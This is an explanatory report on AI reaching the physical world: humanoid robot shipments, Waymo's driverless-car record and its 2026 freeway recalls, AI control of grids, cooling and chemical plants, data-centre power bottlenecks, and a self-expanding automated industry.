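These totals are all small compared with the number of ordinary industrial robots. Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 of those in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The number in use grew by 9% to 5 million, and at that rate it would double in about eight years.

Interact Analysis estimated that about 10% of the humanoids built in 2025 had gone into real applications, mostly small trials. That is roughly 2,000 robots, or one for every 300 industrial robots installed that year. The ratio may change quickly, since China expects to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, but for some time, ordinary robot arms will still do most of robots' physical work.

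China leads in both industrial robots and humanoids. It installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, according to IFR data reported in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Chinese companies made 195,000 of these, so even without counting exports they supplied about a third of the industrial robots installed worldwide. Their share of humanoids is far higher, at about 97% for the first half of 2026 according to both Smart Analytics Global and the Chinese industry group. The two sources differ widely on the total number of humanoids, so their agreement on the share is fairly good evidence for it.

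Stanciuc (2026), in *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide*, attributes China's lead to state support, investment and above all a local supply chain. More than half of the hundred most important suppliers of parts such as gears, motors and 3D sensors are Chinese, so manufacturers in China can build robots faster and more cheaply. The American companies Figure, Tesla and Agility each shipped only a few hundred humanoids in 2025.

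### What buyers do with them

Most buyers have not used their humanoids in production. Entertainment and commercial performances took the largest share of shipments in 2025, according to an IDC ranking reported by CGTN. Research and education came next, followed by data collection, then exhibitions and reception desks. Manufacturing and warehousing came last, in that order.

Some companies buy humanoid robots to collect training data. Operators control the robots all day to record the examples that vision-language-action models need. UBTECH lists data-collection centres among its customers, alongside car factories. These purchases could make later robots more useful, but they also mean that shipments can grow rapidly before the robots do much physical work beyond data collection.

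The balance may since have shifted from entertainment toward factory work. At a Beijing trade show in August 2026, robots picked items off moving conveyors and stacked boxes, alongside the usual dancing, and several exhibitors said they were arranging trials with manufacturers. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, still expects commercial services to adopt robots faster than industry.

### Is the hardware ready?

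The best argument that the hardware is ready comes from tests that change the software but keep the same robot. With a newer model, XDOF's success rate on the same benchmark more than doubled in two months, and Toropov's tripled when a language model replaced conventional control on the same robot. The robots could evidently do more than their earlier software allowed. Teleoperation is another way to test the hardware. If a person can load a dishwasher through a robot's cameras and hands, the hands are good enough for that job, even if no AI model can do it yet. *Robot-Use Agents*, an MIT essay on language models that operate robots, adds that better hardware will still be useful.

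If this view is right, robots already in factories could improve almost as quickly as software, because owners could download a better AI model instead of buying new machines. That would avoid much of the delay that slowed electrification.

The first argument against humanoid robots is that their hands are unreliable. In Google DeepMind's July tests, five-fingered hands on Apollo succeeded 36% of the time at screwing in a light bulb, 40% with a ziplock bag and 32% with a dustpan, although they unscrewed a bulb 92% of the time. Two-fingered grippers on another robot reached 74–90% on different tasks, Humanoid.guide reports. Some of the gap may come from the difficulty of the tasks. Poor control software could also explain part of it, since a hand with 22 separate movements is harder to train than a gripper with one. By November Google DeepMind was advertising "human-level dexterity" in *Gemini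 Robotics 2.5*, but the bracket trial is too narrow to confirm that claim.

Batteries are probably a smaller obstacle. Many humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, whereas a factory arm plugs into the mains. But UBTECH has shown a robot that changes its own battery in about three minutes. Doing this every two hours would take only about 2.5% of its working time, though the factory would also have to buy spare batteries.

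Maintenance is harder to judge because so few humanoids have worked for long. At BMW's Spartanburg plant, Figure found that the forearm failed most often, because it packs motors and cables into a small space that heats up and constantly moves. An industrial robot on two shifts runs for about 4,000 hours a year, more than three times the total for Figure's robots at Spartanburg, and owners expect it to last many years. If a humanoid's hands wear out after a few thousand hours, replacing them could cost more than the labour the robot saves.

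Companies also need to run humanoids close to people, or they lose the advantage of using a factory built for people. The IFR wants manufacturers to design and certify humanoids to international safety standards, according to *IFR names top 5 global robotics trends of 2026* (Hernández Dalas, 2026). Legs make this difficult because cutting the power, which stops a fixed arm, can make a walking robot fall on whoever is next to it.

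## Driverless cars on public roads

Driverless cars have the longest record of AI acting among the public, whereas humanoid robots have mostly worked among trained staff. The cars therefore give the best measure yet of how long it takes to get from a working demonstration to wide use. Their software combines camera images with data from radar and lidar, which measures distance using laser pulses. It predicts where everyone nearby will go, then adjusts the steering and speed many times a second. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest American operator.

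### From a desert race to half a million rides a week

The modern effort began with three competitions that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held between 2004 and 2007.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2004 | In a race across the Mojave Desert, the best vehicle covers just over 7 of 142 miles |
| October 2005 | Five vehicles finish a 132-mile desert course |
| November 2007 | Six vehicles finish a course through a mock town with moving traffic |
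| January 2009 | Google starts its own project, led by a veteran of the races |
| October 2015 | A blind man rides alone in a Google car on public streets in Austin, Texas |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in part of Phoenix |
| August 2023 | California lets Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour |
| November 2025 | Waymo starts taking the public on freeways |
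| November 2026 | Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week |

The last figure comes from Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

As with older inventions, the lead time depends on where the count starts. Driverless cars took 13 years to get from the mock town to a public service, and another six to reach half a million weekly rides. Counted from the 2015 ride in Austin, the whole period was 11 years instead of 19.

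Half a million rides a week is still far from wide use. Tangermann, in *New Data Shows Waymos Are So Safe That It's Almost Comical*, put Waymo's driverless total at 96 million miles in June 2025, and Waymo put it at 271.3 million a year later. The 175 million miles added that year are about one in every 18,000 miles that Americans drive annually. If its annual mileage doubled every year, Waymo would reach 1% of American driving in another seven or eight years and would need more than half a million cars, assuming each drove about as far as today's. It had 4,488 cars in November 2026, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

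### Where the years went

The hardest part was dealing with events too rare to test for quickly. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities are involved in a crash that seriously injures or kills someone about once every 5 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly as safe as a human driver, its chance of driving m miles without such a crash would be e^(−rm), where r is the human crash rate per mile. This chance falls to 5% when rm is about 3, so a developer would need roughly 14 million miles without a serious crash to show with reasonable confidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. Americans suffer roughly one road death per 80 million miles, so the same test for deaths would take about 240 million miles. By mid-2015, Google's test cars had driven themselves only about a million miles.

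Simulation helps, but mainly with situations that engineers think to simulate. The roboticist Rodney Brooks once discussed whether a car could cope with a pedestrian on a pogo stick, but Waymo's cars made mistakes in more ordinary situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the federal road safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then started moving again while its red lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that slowed for flooded lanes but did not stop.

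Waymo also had to repeat some of its testing in each city. It starts on closed courses and then tests in phases on public roads, as Paoletto (2026) describes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Its staff map the streets in detail beforehand. Permits added steps, especially in California, where one agency licenses the cars and another decides whether the company may charge passengers. Arizona had few such rules, which helps explain why Phoenix came first.

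Vehicle supply was probably a smaller obstacle until recently. Waymo buys cars from manufacturers and adds its own sensors and computers. Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that a recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 cars. The fleet grew by nearly half in the following year, to 4,488, but a large car plant can build that many ordinary cars in about a week. Growth was more likely limited by the cost of equipping the cars, or by the pace at which Waymo was willing to expand.

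Accidents involving other companies' cars damaged public trust. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona even though a safety driver was on board. In 2023 a car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

### How much safer are the cars?

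In Waymo's own comparison with human drivers, its cars were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles through June 2026, 82% fewer than the human rate of 3.77. They were involved in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, which is 55 fewer, or 95% fewer, than Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance.

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that it must send to NHTSA whenever someone alleges an injury, no matter who was at fault. Its researchers calculate the human rate from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since busy city centres have more crashes. They also raise the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this last correction, the human rate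 would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be 74%.

Waymo has a stake in the result, but it publishes the data, and journals have reviewed the method. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, made its own comparison over about 50 million driverless miles. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, it reports 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

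The results for individual cities are less consistent. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the human crash rate it uses as a benchmark is nearly three times as high in San Francisco. The insurers' institute, which counted crashes of every severity, found a reduction of 35% in San Francisco and 71% in Los Angeles. The two measures need not agree, but these differences are a good reason to trust the broad result more than the exact percentage for any city.

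The biggest gap in Waymo's comparison is freeways, which it leaves out because the cars have driven too few miles on them. The cars have also driven too few miles overall for the comparison to give a separate figure for deaths. Human drivers crash more often late at night, but the mileage data don't allow a correction for time of day. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow.

The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it sets a lower standard than a sober driver in a modern car would. In a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, Waymo's cars led to 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of human-driven cars therefore can't explain much of the difference, though drunk or inattentive drivers might explain more. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets.

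### Closed lanes, an old fault that returned

Injury statistics don't capture dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes put avoiding another hazard first. Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated the software and began returning them to freeways on June 25.

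The fault recurred in the autumn, when Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo released an update that day to keep its cars out of closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

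California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban became public on November 17, and Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept driving on city streets and continued freeway tests with specialists at the wheel. The department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles, but has set no date for a decision.

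On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, both apparently covering its entire fleet. One concerned incidents involving closed freeway lanes. Waymo said these caused no collisions or injuries, but its only remedy so far was to keep its cars off freeways. The other concerned junctions where a person directs traffic, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal before something blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had already completed the update for that fault on November 6.

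### One fault in every car

Waymo reported in its filing about the spring incidents that 100% of the affected cars had the defect. They all ran the same software, so they could all make the same mistake, whereas one human driver misreading a row of cones doesn't cause thousands of others to do the same. The shared software probably explains why the mistakes came in groups, with seven cars entering closed lanes on one day in May and three on each of two days in November.

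Shared software also makes a good safety record a weaker guide to future risk. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions and calculates its margins of error as if crashes were independent. If a new version had a serious flaw, the risk could rise across the fleet overnight, and data from hundreds of millions of miles with earlier versions would be of little use in predicting it. Waymo tests each version before release for this reason, but it had also tested the versions that drove into construction zones.

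The same arrangement makes repairs fast. In June, Waymo updated 3,871 cars in two weeks. An ordinary recall can take years because owners have to bring in their cars. Human drivers also pass on what they learn from a near miss to hardly anyone else.

Driverless cars can receive a fix long before anyone knows whether it works. Waymo finished updating its cars for the school-bus fault in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. That timing alone doesn't prove that the update failed, since Waymo had also driven more than half of its total miles in that period. The deployment stage of the lead time can shrink to days for software, but testing the fix still requires the cars to encounter enough school buses.

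### Slow whatever the capability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous, however capable the models become. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes three stages: developing new AI methods, building products that use them, and adopting those products. Methods can improve very quickly, but products improve through use. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay from Second Thoughts, explains that the earlier stages need feedback from the later ones.

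Better driving software lets a company test in more realistic conditions, which yields better data for improving the software further. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar cycle in hours. Driverless cars took over two decades because safety limited how much testing could expand at each step. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that such limits will keep slowing the spread of AI in other dangerous tasks, often through regulation. They also think caution helps companies succeed, since Waymo expanded conservatively and now leads, whereas Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit failed partly because of safety problems.

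Waymo's history supports this explanation of the delay, but much of that history is weak evidence about capable systems. The cars of 2007 could not have driven safely through San Francisco even if every regulator had allowed it. The years since 2020 are better evidence, because by then the cars could carry the public without a driver in at least one place.

Waymo's total grew slowly at first and was only about 22 million miles when the company launched its safety hub in 2024, according to Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*. It then rose by about 74 million miles in the year to June 2025 and by 175 million in the following year. Growth may have slowed in spring 2026. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles by the end of March, which implies at most 3.9 million a week over the next three months, compared with over 4 million a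 week at the time of an earlier update. But the latest total covers only five areas, so it leaves out growth in newer cities.

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the first city takes longest because developers have to solve most of the problems there, and the evidence for this is good. Waymo's cars had driven 21 million driverless miles in Austin by June 2026, about 16 months after the company opened there to the public. The whole company took more than three and a half years after its public opening in Phoenix to drive that far. Waymo opened in its first five areas over almost five years, and in at least eight more over the next year and a half. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13 areas in all, while Potter counts 15. Some of the acceleration came from having more cars, but Waymo evidently did not have to start again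 in every city.

Waymo's driving experience transferred well between cities but poorly to freeways. Its cars had driven well over 100 million miles before the company offered freeway rides to the public, yet it had to suspend those rides twice in 2026. The streets in a new city are mostly of familiar kinds, but at a freeway closure the cars must handle cones, signs and police vehicles at much higher speed.

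*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields but objects that they use this to play down its impact. The objection is fair for driving, since a technology that takes twenty years to arrive may still prevent most injury crashes. Delay also does harm. Waymo cites a study by the research organisation RAND that found introducing driverless cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

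Later technologies will probably face some situations as new to them as freeway closures were to Waymo. How long these situations delay them should depend largely on how much harm a mistake does, as Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation also implies. A delivery robot moving at walking pace can misread many more traffic cones than a car at 65 miles an hour before anyone gets hurt, so its developers could safely expand testing much faster.

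## Electricity grids and data centres

A mistake on a power grid can harm far more people than a mistake by a driverless car, because one wrong command can leave millions without electricity. An agent that ran a grid would also have influence over nearly every other machine, since almost all of them need power. Agents need power too, because their models run in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers. Developers want to open data centres faster than many grids can supply them.

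### From milliseconds to years

Power lines store almost no electricity, so a grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. Different systems do this at different speeds, and the time available largely determines what kind of software can help.

| Time available | Job | What does it now | Where AI could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a tenth of a second | Protection, such as disconnecting a line after a lightning strike | Relays that follow fixed rules | Neither kind of AI during the event |
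| Seconds | Keeping the frequency steady | Automatic controls on power stations and batteries | Specialised controllers |
| Five minutes to a day | Dispatch, or choosing which power stations run | Optimisation software and human operators | Specialised models for forecasts, language-model agents for reading reports |
| Months | Maintenance | Engineers and repair crews | Specialised models to predict faults, agents to plan the work |
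| Years | Planning and construction | Grid companies, regulators and builders | Agents for studies and applications |

Frequency control shows why a language model is a poor choice for the faster jobs. Generators across Britain spin in step, at a speed that gives the grid a frequency of 50 hertz, or 50 cycles a second. If a power station fails, the remaining generators have to supply its share and start to slow down. The frequency initially falls at a rate of:

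R = f × L / (2H)

Here f is the normal frequency and L is the lost power as a share of the generators' total capacity. H measures inertia as the number of seconds the spinning machines could supply their full output from their stored energy. If L is 3% and H is 4 seconds, the frequency falls by about 0.19 hertz a second. Britain starts to disconnect customers automatically at 48.8 hertz, which the grid would reach in about six and a half seconds if nothing responded.

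An agent that takes ten seconds to respond would be too late to correct a sudden imbalance between supply and demand on the grid. A faster model would add little, because a battery can follow a simple rule and respond in under a second. Dispatch, which sets how much each power station generates, allows enough time for an agent, but optimisation software already finds a mix of power stations close to the cheapest, and engineers can check that this mix keeps every line within its limits.

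An agent could still help with fast control tasks by writing the software in advance, as Claude did for QuEra's lasers. QuEra tested that software by disturbing a laser 700 times, but no grid operator can do that to a live grid.

### Advice and direct control

The cases so far differ in delegated authority, meaning the actions an agent is allowed to take on someone's behalf. Zhu and Cai describe a range from recommending an action, to taking reversible actions under approval, to changing things directly.

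Google has tried both ends of this range in its data centres. In 2016 DeepMind trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict how the settings of pumps, chillers and cooling towers would affect energy use. The software only recommended settings, which operators then applied. Google reported that this cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%.

Operators found that applying the software's recommendations took too much effort, so by 2018 Google had let the software carry them out itself. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted the results of possible actions and chose those that should use the least energy within the safety limits. It discarded any action whose effect it couldn't predict with confidence. The local control system then checked each instruction again, and operators could return to conventional control at any time. Energy savings grew from about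 12% to about 30% over several months as the software gathered data.

These percentages apply only to cooling. Google said the 40% cut was equivalent to a 15% cut in overhead, which is the electricity used by everything except the computers. Overhead in its data centres at the time averaged about 12% of what the computers used, so the saving at a typical site would have been less than 2% of all the electricity.

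For 35 days in early 2022, an AI from Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, directly controlled the valves of a distillation column at a chemical plant. The column is a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. Standard controllers couldn't cope with this column, so experienced staff had been setting the valves by hand. Yokogawa trained the AI in a simulator and checked it against the plant's past data before connecting it. The plant's owner adopted the AI permanently in 2023, and Yokogawa reported that the column used about 40% less steam than under manual control. That comparison doesn't show how much steam a better conventional controller might have saved.

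In late 2025, Yokogawa and the oil company Saudi Aramco announced that several AI controllers were directly running the part of the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia that uses a liquid called amine to absorb unwanted gases. The companies reported early savings of 10–15% in amine and steam and about 5% in electricity.

Language models have had less authority. In July 2025 California's grid operator announced a pilot of Genie, a program that analyses reports of equipment outages for the control room. Engineers had been searching these reports by hand. Genie only advises the people who operate the grid.

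In a test in Phoenix in May 2025, software from the start-up Emerald AI directly controlled the workload of 256 AI chips in a data centre. When the city's electricity demand peaked, the software slowed or paused less urgent jobs, which cut the chips' power use by 25% for three hours. This was safer than controlling grid equipment, because a mistake would have delayed a computing job but would not have damaged the grid.

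Companies that sell or use these systems reported most of the results, so the exact savings deserve some caution. It is clearer that they trusted specialised controllers, with a limited set of adjustments, to act on equipment in the cooling and chemical plants, where the processes were slow enough for a conventional system to take over.

### Why operators are cautious

Trial and error is expensive in a chemical plant, as it is in a laboratory, because a mistake can ruin a batch or crack a vessel. Old plants also change as pipes clog and valves wear, so a controller that worked last year may be less accurate now.

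On a grid, one fault can cause others far away. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, which did not involve AI, shows how little time people may have to respond. The voltage rose too high in parts of Spain, and generators disconnected automatically to protect themselves. This pushed the voltage higher, so more generators disconnected. The grid collapsed within about half a minute of the first large losses, and tens of millions of people lost power. Disconnecting may have made sense for each generator, but together the disconnections brought down the grid. An AI system that optimised one plant could make the same kind of mistake.

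Older equipment also lacks authentication, a way to check who sent a command. Modbus, a communication protocol from 1979 that many factories and utilities still use, has none in its original form, so a controller using it will carry out commands from any computer that can reach it. Engineers have usually dealt with this by isolating the network, but an AI agent needs a connection to operate the equipment. An intruder who took over the agent would have the same access.

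Automation can still be appropriate on the grid, where relays already disconnect power lines without human approval. Engineers trust relays because they can work out in advance what a relay will do. They can't do this for a language model, which may answer the same question differently each time.

### The agencies' guidance

Government agencies have issued advice on these concerns. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025, concerns operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as power stations, pipelines and factories. CISA, the American agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, wrote the guidance with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain.

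The agencies organise their advice around four principles. Owners should understand the risks of AI, including the risk that staff forget how to run the plant by hand. They should ask whether they need AI at all, since an established method may be enough. They should decide who is responsible for the system and test it away from live equipment first. They should also keep people involved and make sure the plant can run without the AI.

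How much access AI should have to a plant's systems depends on the type of AI. The agencies use a standard scheme that puts sensors and actuators at level 0, local controllers at level 1, systems that supervise a process or a whole site at levels 2 and 3, and office networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and some vendors already build them into devices, for instance to predict changes in grid frequency. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, on data exported from the plant. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can produce plausible but false information.

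The agencies' advice on network design restricts agents further. They prefer systems that push data out of the plant's network without giving the AI permanent access to it. An agent that receives the data can study the readings and recommend a repair, but it can't open a valve. Google's cooling software could not have worked this way because it sent instructions from the cloud to the plant every five minutes. It did have other safeguards that the agencies recommend, such as limits on what the AI may do and a return to conventional control if something goes wrong.

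Where AI does control equipment, the agencies want owners to limit what it does without human involvement. This works for maintenance, where an engineer can take a day to approve a plan, but less well for fast processes. The agencies acknowledge that problems can escalate before operators notice them. In the frequency example, the operator would have six and a half seconds to read, understand and approve a recommendation, so only another automatic system could act as a safeguard.

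Human review also fails if the AI raises too many false alarms. The agencies advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose 10 of a site's 1,000 machines will fail next month, and a model flags 9 of them but also flags 5% of the healthy machines. Engineers will receive about 59 warnings, of which about 50 will be wrong, and they may well start to ignore the warnings.

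The guidance is voluntary, though product-safety law can impose duties. The agencies also note that existing technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing, so a cautious plant owner has few suitable standards for certifying a system.

### How much power do data centres need?

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). That was about 1.7% of world consumption that year, which changemakr.asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027* reports as 28,600 terawatt-hours.

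In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the IEA projected that data centres' electricity consumption would reach about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, Kitson reported in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) adds that this figure comes from the scenario based on governments' stated policies. Actual consumption could therefore differ from the projection.

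The projection implies growth of about 16% a year. Data centres' electricity consumption grew by 17% in 2025, while total electricity consumption grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports growth of 50% for AI-focused centres, but also finds that bottlenecks in energy equipment and advanced chips have tightened.

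Data centres use only a few per cent of the world's electricity, but their demand is concentrated. Morales reported in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) that the IEA counted 93 large "AI factories" with a combined planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of Great Britain. According to O'Sullivan (2026), in *Data centers and AI*, the data centres developers have announced in several markets would together need more power than the local system supplies at its peak. Developers will surely not build all of them.

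Grid companies also have to build lines and transformers for the highest demand, not the average. O'Sullivan reports that the IEA expects about 120 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity by the end of the decade. The projected increase of 515 terawatt-hours a year is equivalent to a constant 59 gigawatts, about half of that capacity, because some of the new centres will open late in the period and their computers won't always run at full power.

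### Waiting for transformers, turbines and connections

The IEA names slow grid connections and shortages of transformers, power electronics, gas turbines and memory chips among the bottlenecks, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

Transformers change electricity from one voltage to another, and a large data centre can't connect to a high-voltage line without them. O'Sullivan reports that manufacturers once delivered large ones in 6–12 months but now take 24–48 months, and up to five years for the biggest. O'Sullivan gives no source for these figures, but the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in 2025 at about 30 months, within the same range.

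A transformer probably doesn't take much longer to make now than it did before the shortage. If a factory could deliver one within a year then, most of today's wait must be time in a queue. More factories could shorten the queue, but they would need electrical steel, copper and workers who can wind and insulate the coils, much of it by hand.

Gas turbines have a similar queue. Turbine orders for data centres rose by 70% in 2025, Eco-Business reports. By late that year, manufacturers were often offering delivery of large turbines around 2030, and some buyers faced waits of up to seven years. The three companies that make most of the world's large turbines have been careful about adding factories, partly because an earlier boom in orders collapsed in the early 2000s.

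Connecting a data centre to the grid can take longer than building it. A data centre takes two or three years to build, but a high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long, and larger grid expansions can take 10–15 years, according to O'Sullivan. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years to get from a connection request to operation, up from less than two years in 2008.

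More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. These include wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres. The number overstates real demand, because developers often apply in several places and build in one. Of the American generating capacity for which developers sought connections between 2000 and 2019, only about 13% was operating by the end of 2024.

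### Which months could planning remove?

In an invented example, a company wants to connect a large data centre through a new substation and a short power line. The transformer takes 36 months to arrive. On the ordinary schedule, the company orders the transformer only after getting every permit. On a better-planned schedule, software speeds up the connection study, agents prepare the permit applications, and the company orders the transformer as soon as the study determines its size.

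| Step | Ordinary schedule | Better-planned schedule | What planning can't remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection study | Months 0–12 | Months 0–2 | Engineers' checks |
| Permits | Months 12–24 | Months 2–11 | Public consultation, seasonal wildlife surveys |
| Wait for the transformer | Months 24–60 | Months 2–38 | The factory's queue and production time |
| Building the substation and line | Months 24–42 | Months 11–29 | Construction work |
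| Installation and testing | Months 60–64 | Months 38–42 | Safety tests |

Better planning shortens the project from 64 months to 42. Faster paperwork alone would save 13 months, and ordering the transformer before the permits arrive would save 12 on its own. Ordering early takes little intelligence, but someone has to risk paying for a transformer that the company may never get permission to use.

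After these changes, more thinking would hardly shorten the project. Even if the study and permits took no time, it would still need 40 months, because the transformer takes 36 months to arrive and four to install. Cutting the transformer's delivery time to a year would bring the better-planned project down to 33 months. Building the substation would then be the slowest step, and only faster construction, perhaps by robots in a more automated industry, could shorten the project much further.

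Cutting ten months from the connection study is plausible. MISO, which operates the grid in much of the central United States, reported in 2025 that new software had taken ten days to reproduce a study that originally took nearly two years. But the software worked from a finished case, while the engineers on the original study also had to wait for information from developers and deal with projects that dropped out.

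The permit stage could easily take longer than in the example. The developers of SunZia, a power line of about 550 miles from New Mexico to Arizona, applied in 2008 to cross federal land and started building in 2023. They received approval in 2015 but later had to change the route, partly because the military objected to its path near a missile range. An agent might have spotted the conflict sooner and redrafted the documents in days, but it could not have decided whether the military's objections should override the planned route.

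### Getting around the grid

Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power. In 2024 the AI company xAI installed 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. The grid could not supply the 150 megawatts it wanted until the following spring, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. It ran many of them before the county issued a permit for 15 in July 2025, and residents and civil-rights groups protested about the pollution. The project moved faster than it could have on grid power alone, partly because the company did not wait for a permit, a step that exists to protect people living nearby.

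On-site generation has limits too, since it needs the same scarce turbines or smaller, less efficient ones. The IEA estimates that gas plants at data centres could supply 15–27 gigawatts, Eco-Business reports. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of the new capacity the IEA expects by 2030.

Another way is to use the existing grid more fully. A power line can safely carry more current on a cold, windy day than on a hot, still one, and operators can use sensors and forecasts to work out how much more. The IEA estimates that such technology, together with rules that allow more flexible connections, could make room for up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts in the queue. AI could probably shorten lead times soonest here, because this approach depends more on better forecasts and control than on new construction.

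Data centres could help by using less power at the few times when the grid is short, as one in Phoenix did in a test of Emerald AI's software. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, equal to about 22 hours at full power. The estimate did not check whether local lines could carry the extra electricity, and flexible data centres would still have to wait for transformers. The Phoenix test used only 256 chips, while a large AI data centre has tens of thousands or more.

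## A fully automated industry that builds more of itself

Building another transformer factory takes steel, machine tools and skilled workers. Other factories can supply the steel and tools, but not the workers. This limits how fast industry can grow, however much its owners invest. If AI-controlled robots could do all the work in mines, power stations and factories, including the factories that make robots, industry could produce its own workforce.

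A fully automated industry that builds more of itself might grow rapidly. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this growth an "industrial explosion" in a 2025 research note for Forethought. The most persuasive version of the argument assumes only that machines can do the jobs people do now at a reasonable cost, and that their owners use much of the output to build more machines. It doesn't require new science or AI that is cleverer than people.

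### From coached workers to tiny machines

Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. At first, AI directs human workers. People might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them as they work, improve the layout of whole factories and coordinate large projects. Three factors together would raise physical output about tenfold:

- Average workers would come closer to the best ones, who produce 1.5–2 times as much as their average colleagues. This gives a factor of about 2.
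- Ordinary firms would run as well as the best firms, for a factor of about 3.
- People who lost office jobs would move into manual work, for a factor of about 2.

The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10. Even 10 is probably too high, because twice as many workers need more machines, or at least a second shift on the existing ones, and the best firms owe some of their lead to better equipment. The gain can also happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

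Robots then replace the workers. Each factory would make parts for machines in other factories, so the group as a whole could reproduce itself without any single robot having to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively put the initial robot doubling time (how long the stock of robots and other actuators takes to double) at about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots.

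Finally, very small machines would build things from tiny components. Small organisms tend to reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, and fruit flies, which have brains and respond to their surroundings, can double in days. On this basis, Davidson and Hadshar think physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. Fruit flies show that complicated things can multiply that fast, but they can't make industrial products such as turbines, and nobody knows how to design a machine that could do both.

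### How reinvestment becomes growth

A simple rule shows what the doubling time depends on. Suppose each dollar of capital, meaning buildings and machines, produces a dollars of output a year. Owners reinvest a share s of the output, and a share d of the capital wears out each year. Capital then grows at the rate

g = s·a − d

and doubles every ln 2 / g years, where ln 2 is about 0.69.

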